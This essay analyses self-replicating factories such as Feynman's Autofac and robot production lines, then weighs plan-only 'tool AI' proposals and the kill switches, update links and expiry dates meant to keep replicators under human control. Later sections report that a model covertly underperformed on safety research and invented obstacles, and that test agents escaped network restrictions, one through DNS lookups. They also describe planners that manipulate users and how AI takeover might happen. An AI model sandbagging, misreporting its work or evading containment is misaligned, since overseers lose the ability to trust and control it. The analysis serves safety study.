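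To make a copy, the Autofac takes in 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts through a door at one end. It first builds a second shed against the other end, to keep the rain out, and then spends about a month filling it with machines. Someone can then carry the new Autofac away and start it elsewhere. Between copies, the machine can make metal parts to order for paying customers.

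Most of the software runs in a distant data centre, which the Autofac reaches by WiFi. An AI model uses camera images of the work to pick the next task from a list kept by project-planning software. Ordinary manufacturing software then works out the tool movements, as it does for any numerically controlled lathe. When the AI can't continue, it sends a request for help to a person, and the answer goes to every Autofac so that people don't have to answer the same question again.

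Feynman estimates the copying time from the work of a human machinist. He took the price of a full-sized machine shop, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages, which came to about a year's work. A professional machinist he asked agreed with the figure. He then made three adjustments:

- The Autofac's machines are a fifth of the normal size. A tool that moves at the same speed has a fifth as far to go, so he divides by 5.
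- The Autofac doesn't sleep or rest, so he divides by 4.
- It is clumsier than a person, so he multiplies by 2.

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

The adjustment for size is the most doubtful. Smaller machines make shorter movements, but the AI still needs as much time to inspect a part or work out why a cut went wrong. If the factor of 5 applied to only half the work, a copy would take 16 weeks.

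### From one to a billion

Feynman expects a thousand Autofacs after one year and a billion after three. That is correct if a machine can copy itself in five weeks, since the number of machines would then double about ten times a year, reaching 2^10 (1,024) after one year and 2^30 (1.07 billion) after three. He expects each machine to make at least seven copies before it wears out. If every machine stopped at seven, the total after three years would be only about 10% lower. But if each copy took 16 weeks, there would be about ten machines after one year and about a thousand after three.

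He would put them on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where he counts 400,000 square kilometres of suitable land with constant wind. Each Autofac uses 3 kilowatts, so a billion would need 3 terawatts, nearly as much as all the world's power stations produce on average. The land would have to supply 7.5 watts per square metre, roughly three times what wind farms usually produce, so power would probably run short before the number of Autofacs reached a billion.

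### The parts that people have to supply

An Autofac also needs vitamin parts. Feynman scaled down the inputs of the US economy and got 92% steel by weight, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including all the electronics. He calls the non-steel parts a "starter pack" and estimates that it weighs about a kilogram. Since 2% of 60 kilograms is 1.2 kilograms, his estimate evidently leaves out the lubricant and cutting fluid, which add another 3.6 kilograms.

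Several commenters on the design thought he had left the hard part to somebody else. One argued that weight is a poor measure of difficulty, and that the price of the parts or the number of people who make them would be better. By either measure, processors, cameras and motor controllers account for a much larger share of the difficulty than of the weight.

Another commenter had worked for a company that tried for more than a decade to fully automate its machining. The machines often ran unattended for six hours or more. But people still replaced worn cutting edges once or twice a shift, spent up to an hour resetting the machine afterwards, and sometimes had to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. The carts meant to carry parts between machines stood idle for ten years. Even so, the automated cells were more productive than manual ones, and the company made a lot of money.

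One commenter estimated that a system able to make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers. It would still need circuit boards, plastics, lubricants, furnace linings and protective coatings, each of which requires equipment that somebody also has to make. Another pointed out that even 1980s chips need a couple of dozen exotic, extremely pure ingredients.

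The objection is persuasive against full closure, but Feynman wanted only a machine that is worth more than its supplies. His proposal is weaker on the help the machine needs from people. If the number of Autofacs doubles every five weeks, the number of questions each one sends to staff has to halve in the same time, or the staff will be overwhelmed. He thinks that fixing each problem once, centrally, might achieve this, but he calls it "a hope and only a hope".

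By 2026 an agent had copied itself across three borders from a single prompt, so a commenter's earlier doubt that AI models could reliably work through a list of tasks now looks mistaken. Cutting metal is different because a mistake can ruin the part or the tool.

Feynman says he proposed the Autofac because it might provide abundance with AI less capable than people, which would reduce the pressure to build anything smarter. This assumes such an AI could run the Autofac, but one commenter calls the plan infeasible unless the controlling AI is near or above human level. If the commenter is right, the Autofac could not substitute for advanced AI and would put such an AI in charge of the factories.

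### How people could stop an Autofac, and for how long

The first Autofac would be easy to stop. If someone cut the data link, it would finish any tool movements it had already received and then wait, much like a machine under broadcast control. One command at the data centre could stop every Autofac at once. Someone could also switch off the electricity. Withholding starter packs would be slower. It would prevent new copies, but existing machines would keep working until their lubricant ran out.

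Feynman's own plan removes some of these controls within about a year, and further improvements would remove the rest.

| What people control | First Autofac | After about a year | Software on board and full closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data link | Cutting it stops the machine | Cutting it stops the machines | The machines keep working |
| Electricity | People supply it | The machines build windmills | The machines have their own |
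| Steel | People supply it | The machines build a steel mill | The machines have their own |
| Electronics and other small parts | People supply them | People supply them | The machines make their own |

Commercial decisions could lead to uncontrollable machines even if nobody wants them. Feynman adds windmills because electricity is much of the running cost, and a steel mill because steel is most of the weight. He has not decided how much of the AI to put in each machine. But every WiFi failure would leave a lot of equipment idle, so an owner has a commercial reason to put more of the AI on board. Anyone who then wanted to stop the machines would need a working receiver in each one.

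Control over the electronics would probably last longest, since chips are so hard to make. But it works only if the supplier can withhold them. The starter pack consists largely of ordinary commercial goods, such as cameras, radios and processors, and an owner refused by one shop could buy them at another. Stockpiles weaken the control further, because a thousand packs in a warehouse could turn a thousand Autofacs into two thousand after the supplier has stopped delivering.

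### How fast robot factories might double

Feynman thinks another route may succeed first. Companies could build humanoid robots that fit into existing factories, and gradually let them replace the workers who make them. The research group Forethought considers what would follow. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it calls a rough research note, expects three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. It tells each of them how to work better and organises whole firms more efficiently. Many office workers also move to manual jobs. Together these changes might raise physical output about tenfold.
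2. Robots replace the human workers and make more robots, as well as the factories that make them.
3. The machines shrink to the molecular scale, because small things are quicker to build.

Self-replication begins in the second stage. Forethought expects a whole set of factories to replicate together, and doubts that any single robot would copy itself. It uses two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take, both of which assume that AI can already control a robot as well as a person controls their body.

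The first method compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

doubling time = value of the factories and equipment ÷ value they add in a year

For US manufacturing in 2022, the note gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added. These must be trillions, since $2.6 billion would be less than $8 for each American. The ratio of capital to value added is about 2.1 years either way. (The note's summary table inverts the formula, but its worked example uses it correctly.) Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of labour, and better management by AI to speed up growth by a factor of 2 to 4, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

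This calculation assumes that everything factories make could go into building more factories, but much of manufacturing produces food, medicines and other goods that can't be used that way. The calculation also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on. If those were worth as much as the factories and had to double as well, the doubling time would be twice as long.

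The second method asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches the best workers might do six times as much, worth $240,000. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months:

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years

Forethought considers this too simple, because today's price applies only if existing factories can make the robots. Rapid growth needs new factories, and companies normally spread their cost over a decade. Building them in weeks would also be very expensive, if it is possible at all. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with AI might then halve it, to about a year or less.

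Both methods arrive at a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both assume that machines work through the night and that AI runs them far better than people do. Forethought puts less weight on the second method and is uncertain about both. Its conclusions also differ somewhat, since the main text settles on the order of a year and the appendix ends with a few years.

Even a year is ten times as long as Feynman's five weeks. He can buy chips and castings from the rest of the economy, while the factories in the note have to reproduce far more of it. The difference matters a great deal for growth:

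| Doubling time | A thousand times as many | A billion times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1 year | 3 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 90 years |
| 1 year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.4 years | 6 years |

The last row reflects Forethought's expectation that robots will get cheaper as companies make more of them. Forethought looked at how costs fell in other industries and concluded that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. The figure for the economy as a whole is three. On that assumption, growing from a thousand machines to a billion takes seven months. A regulator who needs two years to respond would have enough time at the start but far too little by the end.

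Forethought used animals to estimate how fast robot factories could replicate at most. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks, so it suggests that the shortest doubling time for machines is days or weeks. It chose animals with brains because bacteria, though faster, may be too simple to build anything complicated. The analogy is loose, since flies and rats eat ready-made food, while robot factories would have to make materials such as steel.

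Forethought also tried extending the cost trends until there were 10^14 humanoid robots, the number it thinks 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power. The middle estimate gave a doubling time of a few hours, and the most aggressive gave less than a second. Nobody could build a factory in a second, so the trends must break down well before then. Forethought warns in the note that some equipment might not get cheaper as quickly as robots, which would delay everything else.

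Very fast replicators would also have to stop copying themselves eventually and make something useful. Forethought suggests designing them to do so under certain conditions, or having them take instructions from an AI. It presents these as ways to make complex goods with simple machines, but the first amounts to a copy limit and the second to broadcast control. With broadcast control, people's safety would depend on the AI, including whether it could act directly or only produce plans.

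### Takeover and military advantage

Forethought argues that a faster industrial explosion would, other things being equal, let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. An AI that relies on people to run its power stations and replace its chips has a strong reason not to get rid of them, but it loses that reason once robots can do the work.

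This is plausible, but whether people keep control depends on more than how fast the robots multiply. A small group of robots that could keep a data centre and its suppliers running would remove the AI's dependence on people even if the group never doubled. But people could still stop billions of robots if the robots took orders from several separate systems and needed parts that only people made. There is also a risk before the robots arrive, because in the first stage human workers already follow an AI's instructions all day, though they can at least refuse.

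One claim is that a country ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world. The strength of this claim depends on the doubling time. If two countries grow at the same rate and one starts a year earlier, it will be ahead by a factor of 2 if the doubling time is one year, and by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096, if it is one month.

Nobody would gain a decisive lead in the early years of Forethought's forecast. Rivals could also easily spot factories on this scale by satellite, then bomb them or cut off their supply of chips. A country with nuclear weapons could still deter an opponent with far more factories. The danger of a decisive lead is greater if one country's growth speeds up before its rivals have started. Governments that fear this may also remove safeguards that slow production.

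### Robot production in late 2026

Companies have begun to automate the production of robots, but not of robot factories. In September 2026 the Chinese carmaker XPENG opened a line for its humanoid robot, IRON, and one of the robots walked off it after assembly. XPENG says more than 80% of the line's core processes are automated, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled* notes that the company did not reveal how many robots the line was making or how much testing came before the walk. XPENG has since moved the start of mass production to January 2027, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026).

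The 80% covers only steps on the assembly line, so it doesn't measure closure. It leaves out the work of making the chips, motors and batteries that arrive there, and the work of building the line itself, which XPENG did from scratch. If people still have to do some of the remaining 20%, the line can't run without them.

IRON isn't ready to take over their work. MarketBeat's *XPENG Maps Out 2027 Robotaxi Launch and Mass Production of IRON* reports from the company's AI Day in November that the robot's hands are at an early stage and can use only a limited range of tools. XPENG's founder, He Xiaopeng, told the audience, "We seriously underestimated the physical world." IRON's first jobs will be greeting customers and showing visitors around.

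Unlike the Autofac, IRON keeps its software on board. XPENG (2026) says that three chips inside the robot run its AI models, so it doesn't need a data centre to direct it. The robot has emergency-stop protections, and the company plans to send it software updates over the air. Cutting the data link would block these updates but might not stop the robot. This is harmless in a showroom, where a person can reach the robot and it can't build another one.

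Other companies are at a similar stage. The American company Figure said in April that it had made more than 350 of its latest robots and had shown it could produce one an hour. An earlier Figure robot spent ten months at a BMW plant in South Carolina placing sheet-metal parts for welding, and helped produce over 30,000 cars. Engadget describes this work as one specific, repetitive task.

Tesla is planning on a larger scale. It has installed most of a production line in California that should eventually make a million Optimus robots a year. *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that production had only recently started in October and that the full rate of 20,000 a week was at least another year away. Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, said that 10,000 things have to go right and that production will move only as fast as the slowest.

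Musk also wants 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots to practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy", because Tesla lacks the data to train them. Early robots would then help later ones learn skills, which is a feedback loop of a sort, but people and conventional machines would still have to build the bodies. A production line that makes a million robots a year adds to their number at a constant rate. For the number to double repeatedly, the robots would have to build more lines and the equipment in them. None of these companies has shown robots doing that.

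### SpaceX's factories on the Moon

SpaceX, which Musk also runs, has a plan closer to NASA's lunar factory of 1980. Gerut (2026) reports in *‘Pure insanity’* that the company wants robots to mine aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil and build AI satellites from them. An electromagnetic launcher would then throw the satellites into space without rockets. Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer who runs a company that makes lunar rovers, expects the factories to arrive in pieces and have no human workers on site.

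SpaceX's planned Moon factories would make satellites, and the published plan does not describe a factory that copies itself. Chips and other light parts would come from Earth, according to The Next Web's *‘I know this sounds totally nuts’*, so SpaceX could halt production by stopping the shipments. The company has given no detailed plans for the robots, according to The Indian Express' *SpaceX plans to build factories on the Moon, says Elon Musk*.

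SpaceX itself has been more cautious in writing. Before selling shares to the public, it warned investors that its planned data centres in space and settlements on the Moon and Mars relied on unproven technologies and might never make money. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) adds that US law requires such warnings, which also protect companies from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that SpaceX expects to fail.

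Musk has gone further than the plan, saying, according to Webull, that about a million Optimus robots and a gigawatt of solar power would form the first "Von Neumann Probe", able to replicate itself entirely. If each robot weighed 62 kilograms, as IRON does, a million would weigh 62,000 tonnes, about 600 times the mass of the seed that NASA's team designed. At its current rate of about 2,500 tons a year, SpaceX would need 25 years to put them into orbit, although it hopes its new Starship rocket will carry a million tons a year.

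Power would also be tight. A gigawatt would give each robot one kilowatt, a third of what an Autofac uses, with nothing left for furnaces. The robots could not copy themselves entirely until they made their own chips, which SpaceX still plans to send from Earth.

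## An AI that only produces plans

A million robots on the Moon would need someone to plan their work, and Feynman assigns most of that planning to an AI in his design for the Autofac. People who distrust a very capable AI could still let it plan but give it no direct means of acting. It would output designs, schedules and programs for people or simpler machines to carry out.

### Proposals for AI that does not act

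Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known proposal in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He distinguished "tool AI" from "agent AI", and *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool AI then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives, while an agent AI carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool, in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but leaves him to drive.

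An AI that only produces plans is appealing because a person can reject the bad ones. *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease. A person reading both would easily choose the second.

Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the "oracle AI", which is allowed only to answer questions. They also considered how to confine an oracle in case it had dangerous goals of its own.

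Drexler, who had earlier moved the plans out of his assemblers, questioned whether advanced AI had to resemble a single mind with goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a collection of AI services, each of which performs a limited task, and argues that nobody needs to combine them into one agent with open-ended goals. This is the least restrictive of the proposals, because a service may act on the world within its task.

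*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest version, a "Scientist AI" that may explain what it observes and estimate probabilities but may not pursue any goal, even through its choice of words. Bengio and his colleagues want to use it to help scientists, check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and research how to build smarter AI safely.

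Anyone who wants to use one of these systems to run self-replicating machines has to settle separately whether its plans are safe to follow and whether an AI that can only plan could control machines that already have their instructions.

### Choosing a plan by its effects

Karnofsky sketched his planner as a few lines of code, which Yudkowsky quoted in his answer, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. The program goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it by what the user wants and stores the action with the best score. Its last line reports that action. To turn the program into an agent, only that line would have to change, so that it carries out the action instead of reporting it.

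Suppose someone asks for the plan that produces the most solar cells in ten years, starting with one factory on the Moon. Each year, a factory can either build a copy of itself or make 1,000 tons of cells.

| Plan | Factories | Solar cells after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Copy for 3 years, then make cells | 8 | 56,000 tons |
| Copy for 5 years, then make cells | 32 | 160,000 tons |
| Copy for 8 years, then make cells | 256 | 512,000 tons |

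The planner recommends 256 factories. If an off switch in each factory reduces its output by 1%, the plan with switches yields 506,880 tons instead of 512,000, so the planner recommends the plan without them. People who follow the printed plan build the same 256 factories without switches that an agent would have built.

A careful user would ask for switches, but Yudkowsky expected the real difficulties to be harder to spot. No planner can examine every possible action. Even route-finding programs use approximations, so they may return a good route rather than the best one. A general problem-solving AI would return whichever high-scoring answer its methods produced most easily, and its users could not predict which one.

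Users also could not always check a plan afterwards. A planner might propose a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, when no human can verify how the protein will fold. Users might then demand plans they can understand, but that gives the planner a reason to consider how they will react. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI predicts that the patient will despair and commit suicide if told that they will certainly die soon, so it tells them that. It thus gets rid of the disease at no cost, only by answering a question.

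Yudkowsky argued that telling an AI to make suggestions and do nothing else is "just more English" until somebody turns the instruction into mathematics, though he didn't claim that any particular failure was certain. His argument is convincing for any planner that scores its output by its consequences, because the output then works like an action even when its effects depend on a person acting on it.

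### Choosing an answer by its accuracy

Scoring the AI on whether its answers are true is an alternative, but it is not enough if the score arrives after an answer has had its effects. As *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out, the AI could then score better by steering its users towards easy questions, or by making the world easier to predict. If its job were to forecast the number of factories on the Moon, it would score best if every factory ran the same fixed program and nobody could change it.

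*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this incentive by training a Scientist AI only on a fixed set of data, so that nothing that happens after it gives an answer affects its training. The paper also proposes labeling the data so that the AI doesn't pick up human goals by imitation. For example, if a company states that its product is safe, the data record only that the company said so, and the AI has to estimate separately whether the product is safe.

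A further check applies before the system releases an answer. The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The system compares the logarithm of these odds with the answer released and with it withheld. Suppose that the AI predicts a 1% chance of harm if it says nothing and a 2% chance if it answers:

ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.7

If the designers set the limit at 0.5, the system withholds the answer. The rule is stricter about rare harms than about likely ones, since it would allow an answer that raised the chance of harm from 50% to 60%.

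Bengio and Richardson's team also prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster that could not happen by chance, the AI would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do that, and training does not reward it. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse an honest predictor. It also requires a method of labelling the data that the team has specified but not completed.

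The bigger difficulty for self-replicating machines is that an honest predictor doesn't produce plans. In Karnofsky's sketch, it would only predict outcomes, and something else would still have to propose plans and rank them. Bengio and Richardson's team leave this to ordinary code that people can read, which is an improvement because an inspector can see what the code rewards. But if the code ranks plans for making solar cells only by the weight of cells produced, the plan for factories without off switches still comes first, because its honest forecast of 512,000 tons is the highest.

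### Plans with parts missing

A planner can also do poor work without steering anyone. OpenAI described a case in its November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes at length. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that when its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, worked on AI safety, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days, until the researcher switched to another model.

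OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, only the names, comments and documentation differed, so one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the other.

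The model's written reasoning usually contained no warning. When OpenAI excluded the runs in which Astra openly refused, the gap was still 5 percentage points. Excluding those in which it wrote that it would hold back reduced the gap only to 4.7 points. The gap fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI excluded every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research and thought excessive caution was the most likely explanation.

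These were coding tasks, and nobody has run such a test on designs for machines. But the finding is a concern for anyone who wants an AI to plan a safe replicator. To test an off switch properly, somebody has to try to defeat it, which looks like dangerous work. The customer would presumably ask the AI to be careful, and in OpenAI's tests such an instruction widened the gap by half. A plan with a badly designed switch might look complete, and every machine that stored the plan would have the same flaw.

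### Three ways to connect a planner to machines

Even if every plan is sound, a plan-only AI can take only two of the four steps that control requires. It can observe the machines, if people send it reports, and decide what to change, but it cannot reach the machines or make them obey. Whether its decision has any effect depends on who or what receives its plans.

| | People carry out each plan | Machines wait for each plan | Replicators store the plan |
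|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a plan | The people who would carry it out | Whoever can cut the connection | Nobody, after release |
| If the planner stops | People can carry on or stop | The machines finish the current plan and wait | The machines keep working and copying |
| If the planner finds a mistake | It tells people, who change what they do | It corrects the next plan | It can write a correction but cannot deliver it |

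The proposals for tool and oracle AI assume that people carry out each plan. The work can then go no faster than people can read and act, which is a serious drawback if the purpose is to build factories without workers. Yudkowsky noted that most software acts without approval, because getting approval is more trouble than it is worth. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mixture without displaying a suggestion each time.

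An AI that only produces plans is still controlling the machines if they wait for its plans and carry them out automatically. A chess program that only prints its moves is playing the game if a robot arm makes every move it prints. An AI that receives reports from a factory and sends back the next instruction, as in broadcast control, is likewise running the factory. Restricting the AI to planning is a stronger safeguard when each plan lasts longer. People have time to object to a monthly plan before the machines finish it, but if a new plan arrives every second, they can only watch or cut the connection.

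When replicators store the plan, the planner's control ends at release, apart from any limits it wrote into the plan. It may keep observing and making decisions for years, and its forecasts may be excellent, but it cannot influence the machines unless somebody has built a link to them.

### Halting the planner

People who worry about a dangerous AI usually want to be able to switch it off, and OpenAI has built a system for doing so quickly. It had reason to, because in July 2026 AI agents in its cybersecurity tests got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out. A plan-only AI would need similar precautions, because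 it is limited to producing plans only while the barriers around it hold.

In September another model found a gap in those barriers. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, it contacted an outside chatbot through the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses. A monitoring system raised the alarm after about 12 minutes, and a person acknowledged it about three minutes later. But the training run continued for about two more hours because of confusion over whether the monitoring system should have stopped it automatically. A delay of two and a half hours would hardly matter with Autofacs, whose numbers would grow by only 0.2%, but Drexler's imagined replicators, which copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, would multiply 512-fold.

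OpenAI's new system, Control Room, lets people stop research jobs from getting output from a model. Each job has an identification number, which it must include in every request. The software that runs the model checks the number with Control Room and refuses the request if somebody has cancelled the job. A cancellation takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

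Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI did not want to put this protection in the code of each research job because that code changes too often. An off switch built into a self-replicating machine has the same weakness.

Control Room stops a model from producing any more output. CIOL notes that the research program using the model may keep running without it. Machines that wait for each new plan would stop after finishing their current one. But a replicator with a stored plan doesn't need further output from the model, so Control Room can't stop it by refusing requests.

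IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and testing of its strongest models for 11 days after the September incident. If one of those models had written a stored plan for a population of Autofacs, the population would have grown by about 24% during the halt.

### A correction five weeks late

Suppose people release one machine whose stored plan contains a mistake, and the number of machines doubles every five weeks, as Feynman estimated for the Autofac. The planner studies reports from the site and finds the mistake in week 20, when there are 16 machines. It needs five weeks to write and test a corrected plan, and by then there are 32. The table shows the number of machines running the old plan from week 25 on.

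| Week | No update link | Link reaches every machine | Link misses one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 25, after the correction | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 0 | 32 |
| 75 | 32,768 | 0 | 1,024 |

Without a link, the only quick way to use the corrected plan is to put it in a new machine and release it too. Both lines then double every five weeks, so the new line never catches up. In week 50, the new line has 32 machines and the old one has 1,024. Corrected machines remain 3% of the total as long as both lines keep growing.

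People could instead visit the old machines and load the new plan by hand. If they update ten a week, they can outpace the growth only while fewer than about 72 machines are on the old plan. A team that starts in week 25 finishes in a little over four weeks, but one that starts after week 31 falls further behind every week.

A link that reaches all but one machine is much better than no link, but it only gives the planner more time. The planner would still have to notice that some machines were behaving in the old way, which may be difficult if the radio with the broken receiver also sends the reports.

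A faster planner would have helped little without a link to the machines. If it had written the correction instantly in week 20, there would have been 16 machines to reach instead of 32, but it could not have reached any of them.

### Who else can use the link

An update link would let the owners correct every machine, but the machines would also accept a harmful change from anyone who could pass it off as genuine. Without a link, an intruder who wants to change all 32 machines must alter the plan before release or reach the machines one by one, whereas a link lets the intruder change them all with one message. That message can also replace the key that the machines use to recognise their owners, which stops the owners from undoing the damage.

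Requiring several keys helps, but how much depends on the rule. Suppose that in any year each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and, separately, a 1% chance of being lost:

| Keys needed for an update | Chance that a thief can change the machines | Chance that the owners cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

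With two keys, the owners can guard well against tampering or against losing control, but any rule that strengthens one protection weakens the other. A third key improves both protections. These figures assume that thefts and losses are independent, but they might not be. A burglar may find two keys in the same building, or a persuasive AI could convince two keyholders with the same argument.

If the planner holds enough keys to send updates by itself, it can control the machines and is no longer a plan-only AI in any useful sense. If people hold the keys, they have to judge each update before approving it.

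Another option is a link that can only stop the machines. A thief who took control of it could halt production but could not make the machines do anything new. In the example, the owners would stop all 32 machines in week 25, release one with the corrected plan, and have 32 again in week 50. Losing 25 weeks of growth seems acceptable for machines that can build almost anything, although someone would still have to stop the machine that missed the signal.

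### Checking the plan before release

A good enough check before release would make later corrections unnecessary. But a complete plan might be far too long for people to read. At 1,500 characters a minute for 2,000 hours a year, a person would need about 190 years to read the 34 gigabytes that describe NASA's lunar seed. Reviewers would have to read a summary instead and trust whoever produced it.

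Reading a plan's text might not be enough to judge it. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky mentions Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion. The full reason for one of its moves was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A reviewer can still reject obviously unacceptable plans, such as one with no off switch or no limit on copying. Fixing such flaws is easiest before release, when there is only one machine to change.

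A computer could check the whole plan, but not perfectly. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail, a program that examines another program and its input and decides whether to let that program run. A guardrail is "sound" if it blocks everything dangerous and "complete" if it blocks nothing else. The paper proves that no algorithm can be both when the danger lies in how a program behaves. The result is closely related to the undecidability result that Sayama applied to self-replicating programs. A list of forbidden programs also fails, because infinitely many programs behave in the same dangerous way and any list is finite.

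The theorem still allows a guardrail that is sound but not complete, such as approving only plans that have a proof of good behaviour. Rejecting some harmless plans is an acceptable inconvenience when nobody can recall the machines. However, a proof covers only the specified behaviour under the assumed conditions. It would not reveal that someone had forgotten to require an off switch, or that a worn cutter would produce faulty cutters.

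Where there is no proof, an AI could predict what a plan will do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. A Scientist AI would first estimate the patch's benefits and harms, and how uncertain they are. If the forecast is wrong, engineers can often remove a patch, but they can't easily remove a plan from replicators that have no update link.

Forecasts also have to reach much further ahead for a stored plan. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this kind of check with seven AI models in two environments. The predictions became considerably less reliable at longer range, and giving them more influence over decisions did not consistently make the agents safer. Safety sometimes improved even when the researchers had corrupted the predictions, which suggests that some of the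 benefit did not come from the forecasts. The tests involved software agents over a limited number of steps, whereas a replicator's plan may run for many generations.

### Expiry dates and countermeasures

The planner could also give the plan an expiry date, like the termination date in the Foresight Guidelines. If the plan in the example expired in week 30, there would never be more than 64 machines, and nobody would have to reach them to stop them. People should choose the date, because a planner that ranks plans by output would rank plans with later dates higher. The expiry mechanism could also fail, as kill switches in engineered bacteria can.

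A fixed date also stops machines that are working well. To avoid this, people could renew the plan at intervals, and each machine would stop if it did not receive a renewal. After the last renewal, the number of machines could still grow by a factor of:

2^(L/T)

L is how long each renewal lasts and T is the doubling time. With a doubling time of five weeks, the number of machines grows by 15% during a one-week renewal, fourfold during a ten-week renewal, and 37-fold during a half-year renewal. Frequent renewals give people tighter control, but a short radio failure could stop every machine, as with the fail-safe rule.

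Renewals are safer than updates if someone learns to forge them, because a forged renewal can keep the old plan running but can't replace it. A machine with a broken receiver also stops when its last renewal expires, so it can't follow an outdated plan indefinitely. However, machines that need renewals are close to machines that wait for each plan, and whoever sends the renewals has much of a live controller's power. If people let the AI send them, they are relying on the AI to stop the machines when it should.

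If all this fails, the planner could design something to destroy the old machines, like the predators that NASA's team considered. A plan-only AI might be very good at this, since it could study the machines' design for weak points. But somebody has to build the countermeasure, and it starts late. For example, people might release one self-replicating hunter in week 25, when there are 32 machines on the old plan. If the hunters doubled every four weeks and the machines every five, and the hunters destroyed nothing on the way, they would need 100 weeks to match the machines in number, at about 34 million each.

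Freitas preferred defenders that cannot copy themselves. If the hunters can't either, a factory has to make every one. If each hunter can destroy one machine, people need 32 hunters in week 25 and 1,024 in week 50, so it would be better for the planner to design them before anyone releases the first replicator.
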